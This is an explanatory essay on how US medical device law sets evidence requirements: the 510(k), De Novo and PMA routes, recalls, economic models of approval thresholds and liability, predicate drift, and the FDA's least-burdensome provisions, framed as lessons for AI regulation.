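# How Evidence Requirements Shaped Medical Device Safety, and What That Implies for AI Regulation

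## How US law decides what a device maker must prove

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. These include tongue depressors, artificial hip joints, pacemakers and diagnostic software. The *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the FDA's device center, counts 264,670 regulated devices. The present system dates from May 28, 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law. The amendments required the FDA to sort every device then on sale into three classes by how much control each needed, and they set out what the maker of a new device must show before selling it.

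Any law on risky products must specify who produces the evidence and how much is enough. Legislators now face both choices for artificial intelligence (AI), and device law offers fifty years of experience with one set of answers.

### Three classes, and a default

The classes rank devices by risk, but their definitions also depend on how much is known about a device. Class I devices need only general controls, which are duties that apply to every maker, such as registering with the FDA, keeping records and following good manufacturing practice. *FDA Medical Device Reviews* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, places tongue depressors, elastic bandages and reading glasses in this class. Class II devices, such as electrocardiographs and powered bone drills, also need special controls, which may include a performance standard,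 a patient registry or monitoring after sale. Regulators know enough about these devices to write such controls. Pacemakers and replacement heart valves are in Class III. A device belongs there if it supports life, matters greatly to health or may carry an unreasonable risk, and if too little is yet known to write controls that would give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness.

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976 falls by default in Class III, the highest class. This default does not apply if the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to one of an existing type, or puts it in a lower class on request. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) estimates that about two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most of Class I, belong to types that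 the FDA has already exempted from review.

### Three routes to market

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device and argues that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

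Class III devices usually go through premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Makers typically do this with clinical data, meaning results from patients. The statute calls for well-controlled investigations to show effectiveness, but it lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence.

De Novo classification is for devices that have no predicate but pose only low or moderate risk. A maker that wants Class II status drafts special controls to keep the device safe. If the FDA grants the request, it places the device in Class I or II, and makers of similar devices can then cite it as a predicate in a 510(k).

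| Route | What the maker must show | Submissions received, fiscal 2025 | Devices authorized, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 4,151 | 3,238 |
| De Novo | General or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 69 | 27 |
| PMA | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence | 90 | 41 |

The submission counts come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The authorization counts are approximate and come from a search by Emergo by UL, a consultancy. The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the authorizations exclude refusals and the 90 PMA submissions include some requests for major changes to devices already approved. The 510(k) accounts for about 98 percent of the authorizations in the table. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket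 Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defense of the 510(k) program, gave the same share for devices that need review.

Success rates are a poor measure of how demanding each route is. GAO found that from 2001 through 2016 the FDA cleared 51,028 of 61,439 510(k) submissions (83 percent) and approved 506 of 651 original PMA applications (78 percent). Companies choose when to apply, and few would pay for a PMA application they expected the FDA to reject. The time to a decision differs more. By the FDA's figures, it averaged 139 days for 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2024 and 302 days for PMA applications filed in fiscal 2023.

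### A blood warmer goes through the test

Suppose a company builds a machine that warms donated blood on its way from the bag to the patient. A warmer already on the market runs the tubing over a heated metal plate, while the new one shines infrared light on the tubing. Both machines and their numbers are invented, but the steps come from *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance on how its reviewers decide.

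The reviewers first check that the older warmer can serve as a predicate. It can if it was on sale before May 28, 1976 and needs no PMA, if the FDA has reclassified it from Class III to a lower class, or if it received its own 510(k) clearance. The company may cite several predicates, but it must compare both intended use and technology with a single one of them. The company may not rely on one device for intended use and on another, with a different use, for technology.

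Next, the reviewers use the proposed label to check whether the new machine has the same intended use as the predicate. It does, because both machines warm blood for adults. The reviewers would have looked harder if the company had added newborns to the label, because the FDA identifies a change of patient population as likely to affect safety. A new population or disease makes a new intended use only when comparison with the predicate can no longer settle whether the device is safe and effective. The guidance gives the example of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That claim needs a study of patient outcomes, and the tool needs a PMA.

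The third step compares the two warmers' technology. If they had the same materials, design and energy source, the FDA could clear the new one at this point, usually on a written description. The new warmer uses infrared light, a different energy source, so the review continues.

The reviewers then ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. In the FDA's usage, a different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. A hot plate and a lamp can both overheat blood and burst the red cells, or leave the blood too cold. The questions are the same even if the answers differ, so the warmer passes. It would probably fail if it also had software that set the speed of the transfusion, because the risk of setting the wrong speed did not apply to the hot plate. The guidance gives a similar example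 for embryo dissection tools, where a laser raises a question about heat that a mechanical cutter does not.

The FDA reviews performance data only at this point, asking first whether the test methods are sound and then whether the results show equivalence. Suppose the company pumps blood through both machines and finds that each destroys 0.5 percent of the red cells, so the FDA clears the new warmer. The new warmer may never have warmed blood for a patient, because most 510(k) submissions need no clinical data, according to GAO.

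If the FDA refuses a 510(k) because the device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use, or raises a different safety question, the device stays in Class III, and the company must seek a PMA or, if the risk is low enough, a De Novo classification. If the FDA refuses only because the data fall short, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data. According to the FDA, new intended uses account for only about a tenth of refusals, and refusals over different safety questions are rare. A change of technology does not often push a device out of the 510(k) route.

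### Equivalent to what?

If the new warmer in the example instead destroyed 1 percent of red cells, against the predicate's 0.5 percent, the FDA would turn it down. But a second company could get a warmer that destroys 5 percent cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an old predicate that also destroys 5 percent. The FDA would clear this second warmer even though it destroys five times as many red cells as the one it rejected. Neither decision would establish how much damage a patient can tolerate, because the test only compares each warmer with its predicate.

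The FDA describes the 510(k) standard as comparative, in contrast to the independent showing that a PMA requires. The agency argues that reviewers consider safety and effectiveness at every step and can rely on an earlier finding that the predicate type is reasonably safe. The more a new device differs from its predicate in ways that matter to safety, the more evidence the maker must provide. Special controls can also set a minimum standard. If one of them capped cell damage at 2 percent for all blood warmers, the second company would fail however much damage its predicate caused.

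This defense holds where someone once examined the predicate closely or where the special controls are strict, but the law guarantees neither. A predicate can be a device from before 1976, sold before these rules existed. Expert panels later helped the FDA classify such devices, but they judged types of device, such as blood warmers, rather than individual models. A predicate can also be a device that the FDA cleared by comparison with a still older one. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. Comparison with a predicate can preserve the assurance that the predicate had, but it cannot supply any that was missing.

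### Who must prove, and how much

The burden of proof and the evidence threshold are easy to confuse. The burden of proof determines whether the maker must show that its product is safe or the regulator must show that it is unsafe. The evidence threshold is how much evidence, and of what quality, is enough for a decision.

Under both a 510(k) and a PMA, the maker bears the burden of proof and may not sell the device until the FDA clears or approves it. If the maker of the blood warmer submits no data, or inconclusive data, the warmer stays off the market. The two routes differ in how much evidence they require. A bench test comparing the device with an older one can be enough for a 510(k), while a PMA usually requires a clinical study.

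A legislature can therefore leave the burden of proof on makers and still change a great deal by lowering the threshold for sufficient evidence. The least-burdensome provisions of 1997, 2012 and 2016, which limit the FDA to the minimum information it needs for a decision, affect that threshold and leave the burden on makers. A maker that had to submit only a one-page description would still carry the burden of proof, but could meet it with almost no evidence.

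Once a device is on sale, the burden of proof moves from the maker to the FDA. To force a dangerous device off the market, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that it will cause serious harm or death. The FDA then orders the maker to stop distribution and offers a hearing. Only then can it turn the order into a recall. If nobody studied the blood warmer's effect on patients before clearance, the FDA has to gather that evidence afterwards or rely on the maker to act.

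### Recalls

In practice, the FDA relies on makers to recall their own devices. A recall is the removal or correction of a device already in use. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all started voluntarily by manufacturers. In 3,788 cases (96 percent), the maker had found the problem itself. In 145, the maker acted after the FDA found a violation and notified it. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

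A recall classed as voluntary can follow months of persuasion by the FDA. In the one case where the agency formally requested a recall, its inspectors found in 2022 that a company was selling diagnostic devices without approval. The FDA sent a warning letter that November and a formal request the following August, and the recall began later that month. Officials can suggest changes to a maker's plan for a voluntary recall, but they told GAO that they cannot insist on them.

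Under the U.S. Code, a device can no longer serve as a predicate in the equivalence test if the FDA initiates its removal from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. A recall that the maker starts on its own does not disqualify the device, so the old blood warmer could be the subject of a serious recall and still serve as the predicate for the next blood warmer.

The FDA grades each recall by the hazard of using the device:

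- **Class I** means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. GAO's example is a heart pump whose catheters pierced the wall of the left ventricle. There were 350 such recalls, about 9 percent of the total.
- **Class II** means temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, as with artificial joints packed in defective bags that let the parts oxidize. These made up 88 percent, or 3,468 recalls.
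- **Class III** means that harm is unlikely, as when a maker printed the date of manufacture on a breathing circuit in place of the expiration date. There were 116.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite direction from device classes. Recalls are ranked by hazard, with Class I the most serious, whereas a device's class number rises with the amount of control it needs. A pacemaker, which is a Class III device, could therefore undergo a Class III recall over a misprinted box, while a faulty Class II device could be subject to a Class I recall.

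GAO also found that FDA had too few staff overseeing recalls. FDA officials said they often skip in-person checks on whether a recall reached users, and often don't read makers' progress reports, because staff must focus on the most dangerous recalls and the early stages of each recall. FDA aims to close a recall within three months after the maker finishes it, but it missed that target for 74 percent of recalls. It had begun hiring three more recall staff, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, noted that the device center's report for 2025 left out the total number of staff, which earlier reports had included.

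Recalls are therefore an awkward measure of harm. A device can be recalled only after someone notices a fault, and the party best placed to notice is the company that would pay for the recall. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a blanket for treating hypothermia had burned patients and that its maker had not reported the burns, although the law required it to. The blanket was not recalled until December 2024, so any earlier count of recalls would have missed it. A high count is also hard to interpret, because it can come from dangerous products or from careful companies that report faults early.

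The counts also treat very different recalls as equal. GAO counted 3,934 recall events, some of which involved only a software fix or a corrected label. Kramer and colleagues point out that a recall can affect anywhere from a handful of units to millions, and that more thorough review before sale would not have prevented some recalls. For example, testing a device's original design would not reveal a defect introduced during manufacturing.

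Recalls are weakest as evidence about effectiveness. A device that breaks tends to prompt complaints, but a maker may never have a reason to recall a device that works as designed and does nothing for the patient.

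## What theory predicts when the evidence requirement is lowered

A regulator that decides on incomplete evidence makes two kinds of mistake. It approves some products that turn out to be unsafe, and it rejects or delays some that would have helped people. Lowering the evidence threshold generally leads to more unsafe approvals, but it also makes development cheaper and gets good products to people sooner. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how bad each mistake is and what testing costs. It also depends on how makers react to the new rule, which is much harder to predict.

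### Two errors and a cutoff

Suppose 1,000 new devices come up for review and 100 of them are unsafe. The regulator's test catches 90 percent of the unsafe devices and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the safe ones. Ten unsafe devices and 855 safe ones pass, so about 1.2 percent of approved devices are unsafe. Congress then tells the regulator to accept a cheaper test that catches only 60 percent of unsafe devices. Forty unsafe devices now pass, along with the same 855 safe ones, and the unsafe share rises to about 4.5 percent. The numbers in this example are invented, as are the other cases in the table, which vary the mix of applicants.

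| Test | Unsafe share of applicants | Unsafe devices approved | Safe devices approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | 10% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Catches 60% | 10% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Catches 60% | 20% (easier test attracts worse devices) | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Catches 60% | 3% (makers fear lawsuits) | 12 | 922 | 1.3% |
| Catches 90% | 3% (makers fear lawsuits) | 3 | 922 | 0.3% |

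Whether a 4.5 percent share of unsafe devices is too high depends on how much harm an unsafe device does compared with the good a safe one does. Suppose a safe device brings a gain G and an unsafe one a loss L. If a device has probability q of being safe, approving it does more good than harm on average when qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L). Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, call this break-even point the myopic cutoff. If an unsafe device does 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the cutoff is 95 percent. Of the devices that pass the weaker test, 95.5 percent are safe, so approving them as a group does slightly more good than harm.

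The stronger test could still be the better choice. If the benefit of one safe device counts as one unit, the stronger test yields a net benefit of 855 − (19 × 10) = 665 units, and the weaker test yields 855 − (19 × 40) = 95. The weaker test is better only if it saves more than 570 units in testing costs and delay, or over half a unit per device reviewed. If an unsafe device did only twice as much harm as a safe one does good, the gap would shrink to 60 units, and the weaker test might well be better.

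Congress could also keep the original test and lower the pass mark, which would let through more safe devices as well as more unsafe ones. If the share of safe devices wrongly rejected fell from 5 percent to 1 percent and 40 unsafe devices still passed, patients would gain 36 safe devices and be exposed to 30 more unsafe ones. That trade might be fair if the devices were reading lamps, but it would be terrible if they were heart valves.

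### Makers choose how much to test

In the example the regulator runs the test, but in practice the maker designs the studies, pays for them and decides when to stop. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the maker gathers results over time and pays for as long as testing continues. Everyone sees the results and updates the probability that the product is good. The maker applies for approval when that probability reaches the level the regulator requires, and gives up if it falls too low. Approval is worth the same to the maker whether the product is good or bad, so the maker has no use for evidence beyond what approval requires.

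If testing were nearly free and delay harmless, a regulator that required a 95 percent chance that a device was safe, and could only accept or refuse what makers brought, would approve all 900 safe devices and about 47 of the 100 unsafe ones. Then 95 percent of the approved devices would be safe, and the harm from the 47 would cancel the benefit from the 900. If the requirement fell below 90 percent, makers would run no tests, because an untested device already has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

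Testing costs money, though, so a stricter evidence requirement also has drawbacks. Makers who face a long approval process give up sooner after disappointing early results, and some of the products they drop are good. The regulator doesn't pay for the studies, so it tends to require more evidence than is best for society.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match to the history of US drug law. In the early twentieth century, companies chose what evidence to present, and doctors decided whether to accept it. A 1938 law let the FDA ask for more. After 1962, the agency could commit to a standard before research began. In the model, the standard is highest under the 1938 arrangement, because the regulator can always ask for another study. A regulator that commits in advance sets a somewhat lower standard to keep companies from giving up, and both sides do better. When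 testing is cheap and delay does little harm, advance commitment is also better for society than leaving the evidence to companies. Once testing is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does best when the evidence is left to companies.

This is a serious argument for asking for less evidence, but it rests on generous assumptions. The model counts the maker's profit as part of social welfare. If each approved device earned its maker half of what a safe device is worth to patients, the 95 percent cutoff would drop to 92.5 percent for that reason alone. The model also assumes that the maker cannot hide a bad result. And "high enough" is a point on the model's scale, so we can't tell from the result whether hip implants or infusion pumps are past it.

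### Who applies and who buys

A weaker test can also change which devices makers submit for approval. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a maker that knows more about its product than the regulator does. Suppose a stronger product has worked in 4 of 10 past trials and a weaker one in 3 of 10, and the regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 41 percent. One more success takes the stronger product to 5 of 11, or 45 percent. The weaker one needs two more successes in a row to reach 5 of 12, or just under 42 percent. If the regulator could not veto products, neither maker would pay for another trial.

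The regulator cannot tell which kind of maker is applying. If it approved every application, every maker would apply, so it often has to reject some applications to deter weaker makers. A lower threshold deters fewer of them. If the share of unsafe applicants doubles to 20 percent, the weaker test approves 80 unsafe devices and 760 safe ones, so 9.5 percent of approved devices are unsafe. More than half of the rise from 1.2 percent then comes from the change in applicants. If an unsafe device does 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good, patients would be better off with none of these devices on the market.

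The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, and the mix could also move the other way. A cheaper route may bring in small firms that have good devices but could never have paid for a large trial. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, makers abandon such products too early.

Buyers also react to changes in the evidence requirement. In the second half of Carpenter and colleagues' model, users try one product at a time and switch when an alternative looks better. Approval makes users less uncertain about new products, so they move to superior ones sooner, even if approval hardly improves average safety. By this logic, a lower evidence threshold could slow the spread of good devices, because a surgeon who knows less about a new implant has more reason to stay with the old one. As support, Carpenter and colleagues cite research that found Americans ate more of the foods their states regulated, although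 those states did not generally require approval before sale.

The confidence effect disappears if users distrust the regulator or never see the test results. The model's assumption that the results reach everyone is optimistic. The model also leaves out fraud and sudden failures, and it includes only some of the costs of regulation.

### When lawsuits can take up the slack

Liability gives makers another reason to be careful. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and regulation in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

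His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts these considerations, apart from running costs, into a formula. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h, the firm owns assets y, and victims sue with probability q. The socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, but the firm minimizes x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y). A firm with $20 million in assets and an even chance of being sued over a $100 million harm will therefore act as if the harm were $10 million. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator cannot see each firm's h, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for firms whose accidents would do less harm and too lax for those whose accidents would do more.

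Shavell concludes that liability and safety regulation usually work best together, with a lower regulatory standard than would be needed without liability, because the threat of suits already pushes riskier firms to do more than the minimum. The standard should not be lowered if suits are so rare, or firms so poor, that liability adds nothing. Safety regulation is unnecessary if every victim sues and every firm can pay in full.

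If fear of lawsuits cuts the unsafe share of applicants in the running example from 10 percent to 3 percent, the weaker test leaves 1.3 percent of approved devices unsafe, almost as few as before the test was weakened. That is a large drop in unsafe applicants, and fully offsetting the weaker test would require a drop to 2.7 percent. Makers also presumably feared lawsuits before Congress changed the test, so the original 10 percent already reflects some liability. In Shavell's model, a firm takes the care the regulator requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. A lower standard therefore never makes a firm more careful, and liability only limits how much less careful it becomes. The unsafe share would fall only if the threat of lawsuits grew as the standard was lowered.

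The deterrent effect of liability also depends on how well makers can predict what a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if the court finds that it took too little care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that a firm with a fairly clear idea of the court's standard will take more care than is socially best, because a little extra almost guarantees that it won't have to pay. A firm that can only guess at the standard takes too little, because extra care barely changes its odds in court and the firm may escape liability anyway. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a settled standard and genetic engineering, then new, as an example of an unsettled one. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the argument needs one more mild assumption.

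A regulatory minimum helps in the unsettled case but makes things worse in the settled one, where firms are already too careful. Lowering the evidence requirement should therefore do less harm for bandages than for a new kind of implant. Serious injuries complicate this prediction, because money cannot fully compensate for death or lasting disability. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inefficient when compensation is partial and victims can affect their own exposure to risk.

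### Small losses along a chain

These models treat each product separately, but under the 510(k) pathway, a cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. If each device is slightly worse than its predicate, the losses can add up.

Drug researchers have studied this problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment passes such a trial and then becomes the standard for the next. The margins are often wide. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined 174 trials and found a median margin of 10 percentage points among the 112 with a yes-or-no outcome, such as cured or not cured.

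A trial with that margin can be large enough that a treatment just as good as the old one passes 90 percent of the time. Under the usual statistical rule, a treatment that is 10 points worse then passes only 2.5 percent of the time, but one that is 2 points worse passes about 74 percent of the time. If five new treatments are each 2 points worse than the one before, and each is compared with the one before in such a trial, all five pass about 22 percent of the time. The fifth is then 10 points worse than the original, and a direct comparison with the original would have had a 97.5 percent chance of rejecting it.

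Sloppy trials make this worse. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell a good treatment from a bad one will usually fail a product that must be shown to be better, but may pass one that only has to be shown to be no worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients in each group end up with the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to 8 or even 10 percent. These percentages don't apply to a 510(k), which often involves no patients, but it has the same weakness, because a bench test that cannot detect the relevant harm will make almost any device look equivalent to its predicate.

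Trials of heart devices come closer to the 510(k) situation. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that comparisons of stents or valves from different makers often allowed a relative increase of more than 50 percent in bad outcomes. If three generations in a row each had a 50 percent higher rate of bad outcomes than the last, the rate would more than triple. That is a worst case, and a device right at the margin would rarely pass even one trial.

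Drift can happen even when every measurement is perfect. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, consider a rule that accepts a software update if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and worsens no other by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and a program detects 87 percent of strokes and correctly clears 89 percent of healthy patients. One update gains a point on the first measure and loses two on the second, and the next does the reverse. The rule accepts both, but together they leave the program a point worse on each measure. After ten such pairs, it detects 77 percent of strokes and clears 79 percent of healthy patients.

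In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple approval rules regularly led to drift, including a rule that compared each update only with the version then in use. Rules that limited the total number or share of bad approvals over the whole series of updates kept drift low and still let most good updates through. The simulations covered the easy case, in which the patient population does not change.

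### When drift does not occur

Quality can also hold steady or improve along a chain of comparisons, depending largely on what makers submit. Gladstone and Vach simulated trials, varying the share of new treatments that were worse than the old ones. When half were worse, on average 36 percent of those that passed were worse. When 69 percent were worse, 52 percent of those that passed were. These figures count even trivial differences as worse, and they assumed the starting shares rather than measuring them. Still, comparison filters out some bad products, and if makers are mostly trying to improve on the last device, average quality should rise.

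A fixed standard also limits drift. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the first drug's original results against placebo. Researchers can also compare every version in a single trial, as *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does with several lengths of treatment. For devices, a special control, such as the cap on cell damage in blood warmers, can serve as the fixed standard.

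Comparing every update with the original product has drawbacks too. A product that improves by 8 points over the years could lose the whole gain and still pass, because it would match the original. If a maker submitted a bad update every month for five years, and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, about three of the 60 would pass.

The 510(k) rules let a manufacturer cite an old device as its predicate instead of the latest one. This shortens the chain of predicates, which helps if the old device was well tested. But it also means the manufacturer doesn't have to match any improvements made since.

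### Predictions for the device record

If makers test mainly to win approval, the firmest prediction is that they should submit less evidence once the FDA asks for less. More devices should then reach the market. If the evidence in applications did not change after 1997, either the least-burdensome provisions changed little in practice or makers had other reasons to test.

In theory, lowering the evidence requirement could either raise or lower injuries. Injuries should rise if makers submit more unsafe devices or the weaker test misses more of them. They could fall if cheaper approval leads to better devices that replace older ones, or if makers become more exposed to lawsuits and take more care. Any rise should be largest for small firms with few assets, for harms that are hard to trace to a device, and for new technology, because lawsuits are the weakest check in those cases. The economist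 Parker Rogers's estimates for device types moved to a lower class are direct evidence on whether injuries rise or fall.

The confidence model predicts that devices with less evidence will be adopted more slowly. Sales data could test this. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses differences between US and European rules to study how testing requirements affect device markets. The drift model predicts more problems the further a device is from a directly tested ancestor. Researchers have suspected this pattern in lines of hip implants and surgical mesh.

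A simple comparison of devices approved through the two main routes to market would not test these predictions, because regulators apply the strictest tests to the riskiest devices. Suppose 40 percent of the devices sent down the strict route are unsafe, and the test catches 90 percent of them. On the lighter route, 5 percent are unsafe, and the test catches 60 percent of them. If both routes wrongly reject 5 percent of safe devices, about 6.6 percent of devices approved by the strict route would be unsafe, against 2.2 percent on the lighter one. The strict route would appear to produce more dangerous devices even though its test is better. A fairer study would follow the same type of device before and after the rule changed, and compare it with similar types whose rules stayed the same.

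## What the least-burdensome laws changed at the FDA

In 1997, 2012 and 2016, Congress told the FDA to limit what it asks of device makers, but left the standards for clearance and approval unchanged. If makers mainly gather the evidence that the FDA demands, these laws should have reduced the evidence behind new devices, but only if reviewers asked for less. It is hard to establish whether reviewers did so, because the FDA had no way of measuring this for twenty years.

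### What the three laws say

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 limited the evidence the FDA can request on each of the two main routes to market. When a 510(k) device differs in technology from its predicate, the FDA "shall only request information that is necessary to making substantial equivalence determinations." It must also consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence. For a PMA, the FDA can specify clinical data only if it determines that the data are necessary to establish effectiveness. It must then consult the applicant and consider the least burdensome suitable way to show effectiveness that has a reasonable chance of leading to approval. The FDA's guidance for staff and industry, *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019), sets out these clauses and the later ones.

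The 1997 law did not define "necessary," so a reviewer could call a second study necessary because the first had left some doubt. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 narrowed the term to mean the "minimum required information" that would support a finding of substantial equivalence or of reasonable assurance of effectiveness. On a literal reading, the FDA may no longer request the second study if the first barely supports the finding.

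The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 extended the least-burdensome rule to the FDA's requests for more information during a PMA review, and this time the clause covered safety as well as effectiveness. It also required the agency to consider how postmarket information (data gathered once a device is on sale) could help meet the standard. According to GAO's 2017 audit, a significant decision such as denying a PMA must now include a brief statement of how the FDA applied the least-burdensome requirements. The act made training in those requirements mandatory for everyone who reviews devices, including supervisors.

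The statute also says, alongside each of these limits, that they do not change the standards for premarket approval or substantial equivalence.

### How evidence can change under a fixed standard

The evidence can still get weaker under that last clause. In the earlier invented example of a stronger and a weaker safety test, a device that passes the stronger test is 98.8 percent likely to be safe, and one that passes the weaker test is 95.5 percent likely to be. If the law requires a device to be at least 95 percent likely to be safe, both meet the standard. A reviewer who was free to choose could ask for the stronger test, but one who may request only the minimum has to accept the weaker one. More unsafe devices then pass review, even though the standard is still 95 percent.

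The actual standard sets no numerical threshold, which probably gives the least-burdensome rule more effect. The regulation on "valid scientific evidence," which the FDA (2002) quoted in its earlier guidance on the provisions, accepts anything from well-controlled investigations down to well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a device. When several of these could support the same finding, a duty to ask for the minimum favors those that are less burdensome to produce.

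The rule should make little or no difference for a device that everyone agrees needs a trial. If no bench test could bring the device up to 95 percent, a patient study is the minimum, and the FDA can insist on one or refuse the device. The effect should be largest where reviewers have discretion over what evidence to require.

### From "most appropriate" to "minimum"

The FDA's reading of the rule has become stricter on its reviewers over time. Its first attempt, a draft titled *Evidence Models for the Least Burdensome Means to Market* (1999), centered on two questions about each device: whether existing evidence was sufficient and, if not, how best to get the rest. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association, a trade group, proposed a more definite approach, in which the FDA would start with the kinds of data that are easiest to gather and move to the next level only when those could not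 answer the question. The FDA objected that makers would have to finish each level, and reviewers would have to assess it, before anyone could reliably move to the next. It expected this to add rounds of review and delay approvals. It also warned against assuming that a randomized trial is always more burdensome, since ruling out bias takes more work with other designs.

In 2002 the FDA defined "least burdensome" as a successful way of resolving an issue that involves "the most appropriate investment of time, effort, and resources" by industry and the agency. That wording allows a large study if one is the most appropriate investment. The 2019 guidance changed the definition to "the minimum amount of information necessary to adequately address a relevant regulatory question," obtained in the most efficient manner at the right time, and summarized the idea as "need to know versus nice to know."

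The 2019 guidance also covers everything the FDA does with devices, including handling injury reports and moving device types to lower classes, while the 2002 guidance dealt mainly with decisions before sale. It recommends a "bottom-up approach" to requests for evidence, in which a reviewer of a 510(k) should first consider whether a written description is enough, then bench tests, then animal or biocompatibility studies, and clinical data last. The trade group proposed something close to this in 1999, although the FDA presents it as a way for reviewers to think through a request and does not tell makers to run every test in that order. Neither guidance is legally binding, and both say that the approval standards remain the same.

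Some of the 2019 examples look harmless. The FDA had asked makers of certain bone plates and screws for mechanical tests, then accepted detailed engineering analyses instead. Engineers understand how a metal plate of a given shape and alloy behaves under load, so the reviewer may learn nearly as much from a calculation as from breaking another plate.

The leadless pacemaker, which sits inside the heart and has no wires, is a more troubling example. The FDA left questions about its long-term safety and effectiveness to studies that would follow approval. Some questions can hardly be answered any other way, because waiting ten years for ten-year data would keep the device from everyone. But the arrangement depends on someone finishing the studies. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* covers devices that won premarket approval in 2010 and 2011. Within three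 to five years, researchers had completed 13 percent of the studies begun after approval, and 75 percent were still under way. Many of those may have been on schedule, but patients were already receiving the devices before the studies had answered these questions.

### What the FDA's letters show

When a submission lacks something important, the FDA sends the maker a formal letter asking for it. The least-burdensome rule ought to limit these requests, and GAO counted the letters for fiscal years 2001 through 2016. The figures below are a selection. A rate can exceed 100 because the FDA can send several letters about one submission.

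| Fiscal year of submission | Letters per 100 510(k)s | Letters per 100 PMA applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 61 | 54 |
| 2004 | 74 | 87 |
| 2007 | 120 | 106 |
| 2010 | 174 | 105 |
| 2012 | 155 | 88 |
| 2013 | 88 | 86 |
| 2014 | 82 | 61 |
| 2016 | 88 | 67 |

The PMA rate peaked at 113 in 2008, but it is calculated from small numbers. In 2012 the FDA received only 24 applications, so three more letters would have raised the rate from 88 to 100. The 510(k) counts are much larger, though GAO had to estimate them from the percentages of submissions that received one, two, three or four letters.

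510(k) letters nearly tripled between 2001 and 2010, which would be odd if the 1997 law had simply made reviewers ask for less. Reviewers were citing the law for most of that period. In the 73 letters GAO sampled, those from 2001 through 2009 included a standard acknowledgment of the least-burdensome requirements, and the practice stopped in 2010.

Reviewers may have become more demanding despite the law, or makers may have been submitting less evidence. A maker that expects the FDA to ask for only the minimum has a reason to submit little and wait to see whether the agency requests more, which leads to more letters. The counts are consistent with both explanations, which would call for opposite remedies.

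The sharp fall after 2012 is also hard to interpret. Device makers pay fees that help fund FDA reviews, and each time Congress renews the fees, about every five years, the FDA commits to performance goals it has negotiated with industry. FDA officials credited the fall to the 2012 agreement, under which the agency began checking that submissions were complete before accepting them and handled more questions informally. A question the FDA once sent in a letter may now go out in an email, and the maker still has to answer it. Congress also redefined "necessary" in the same 2012 statute that renewed the fees, so the timing doesn't show how much the agreement or the new definition contributed to the fall.

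The FDA's requests also vary widely from letter to letter. In one PMA letter in GAO's sample, the agency asked for a study with more patients and longer follow-up. In one 510(k) letter, it asked for extra drawings because the originals did not show every component. Each letter counts once, so the FDA could halve the number of letters by dropping requests for drawings without changing the evidence on safety, or it could stop asking for trials while the number of letters stayed the same.

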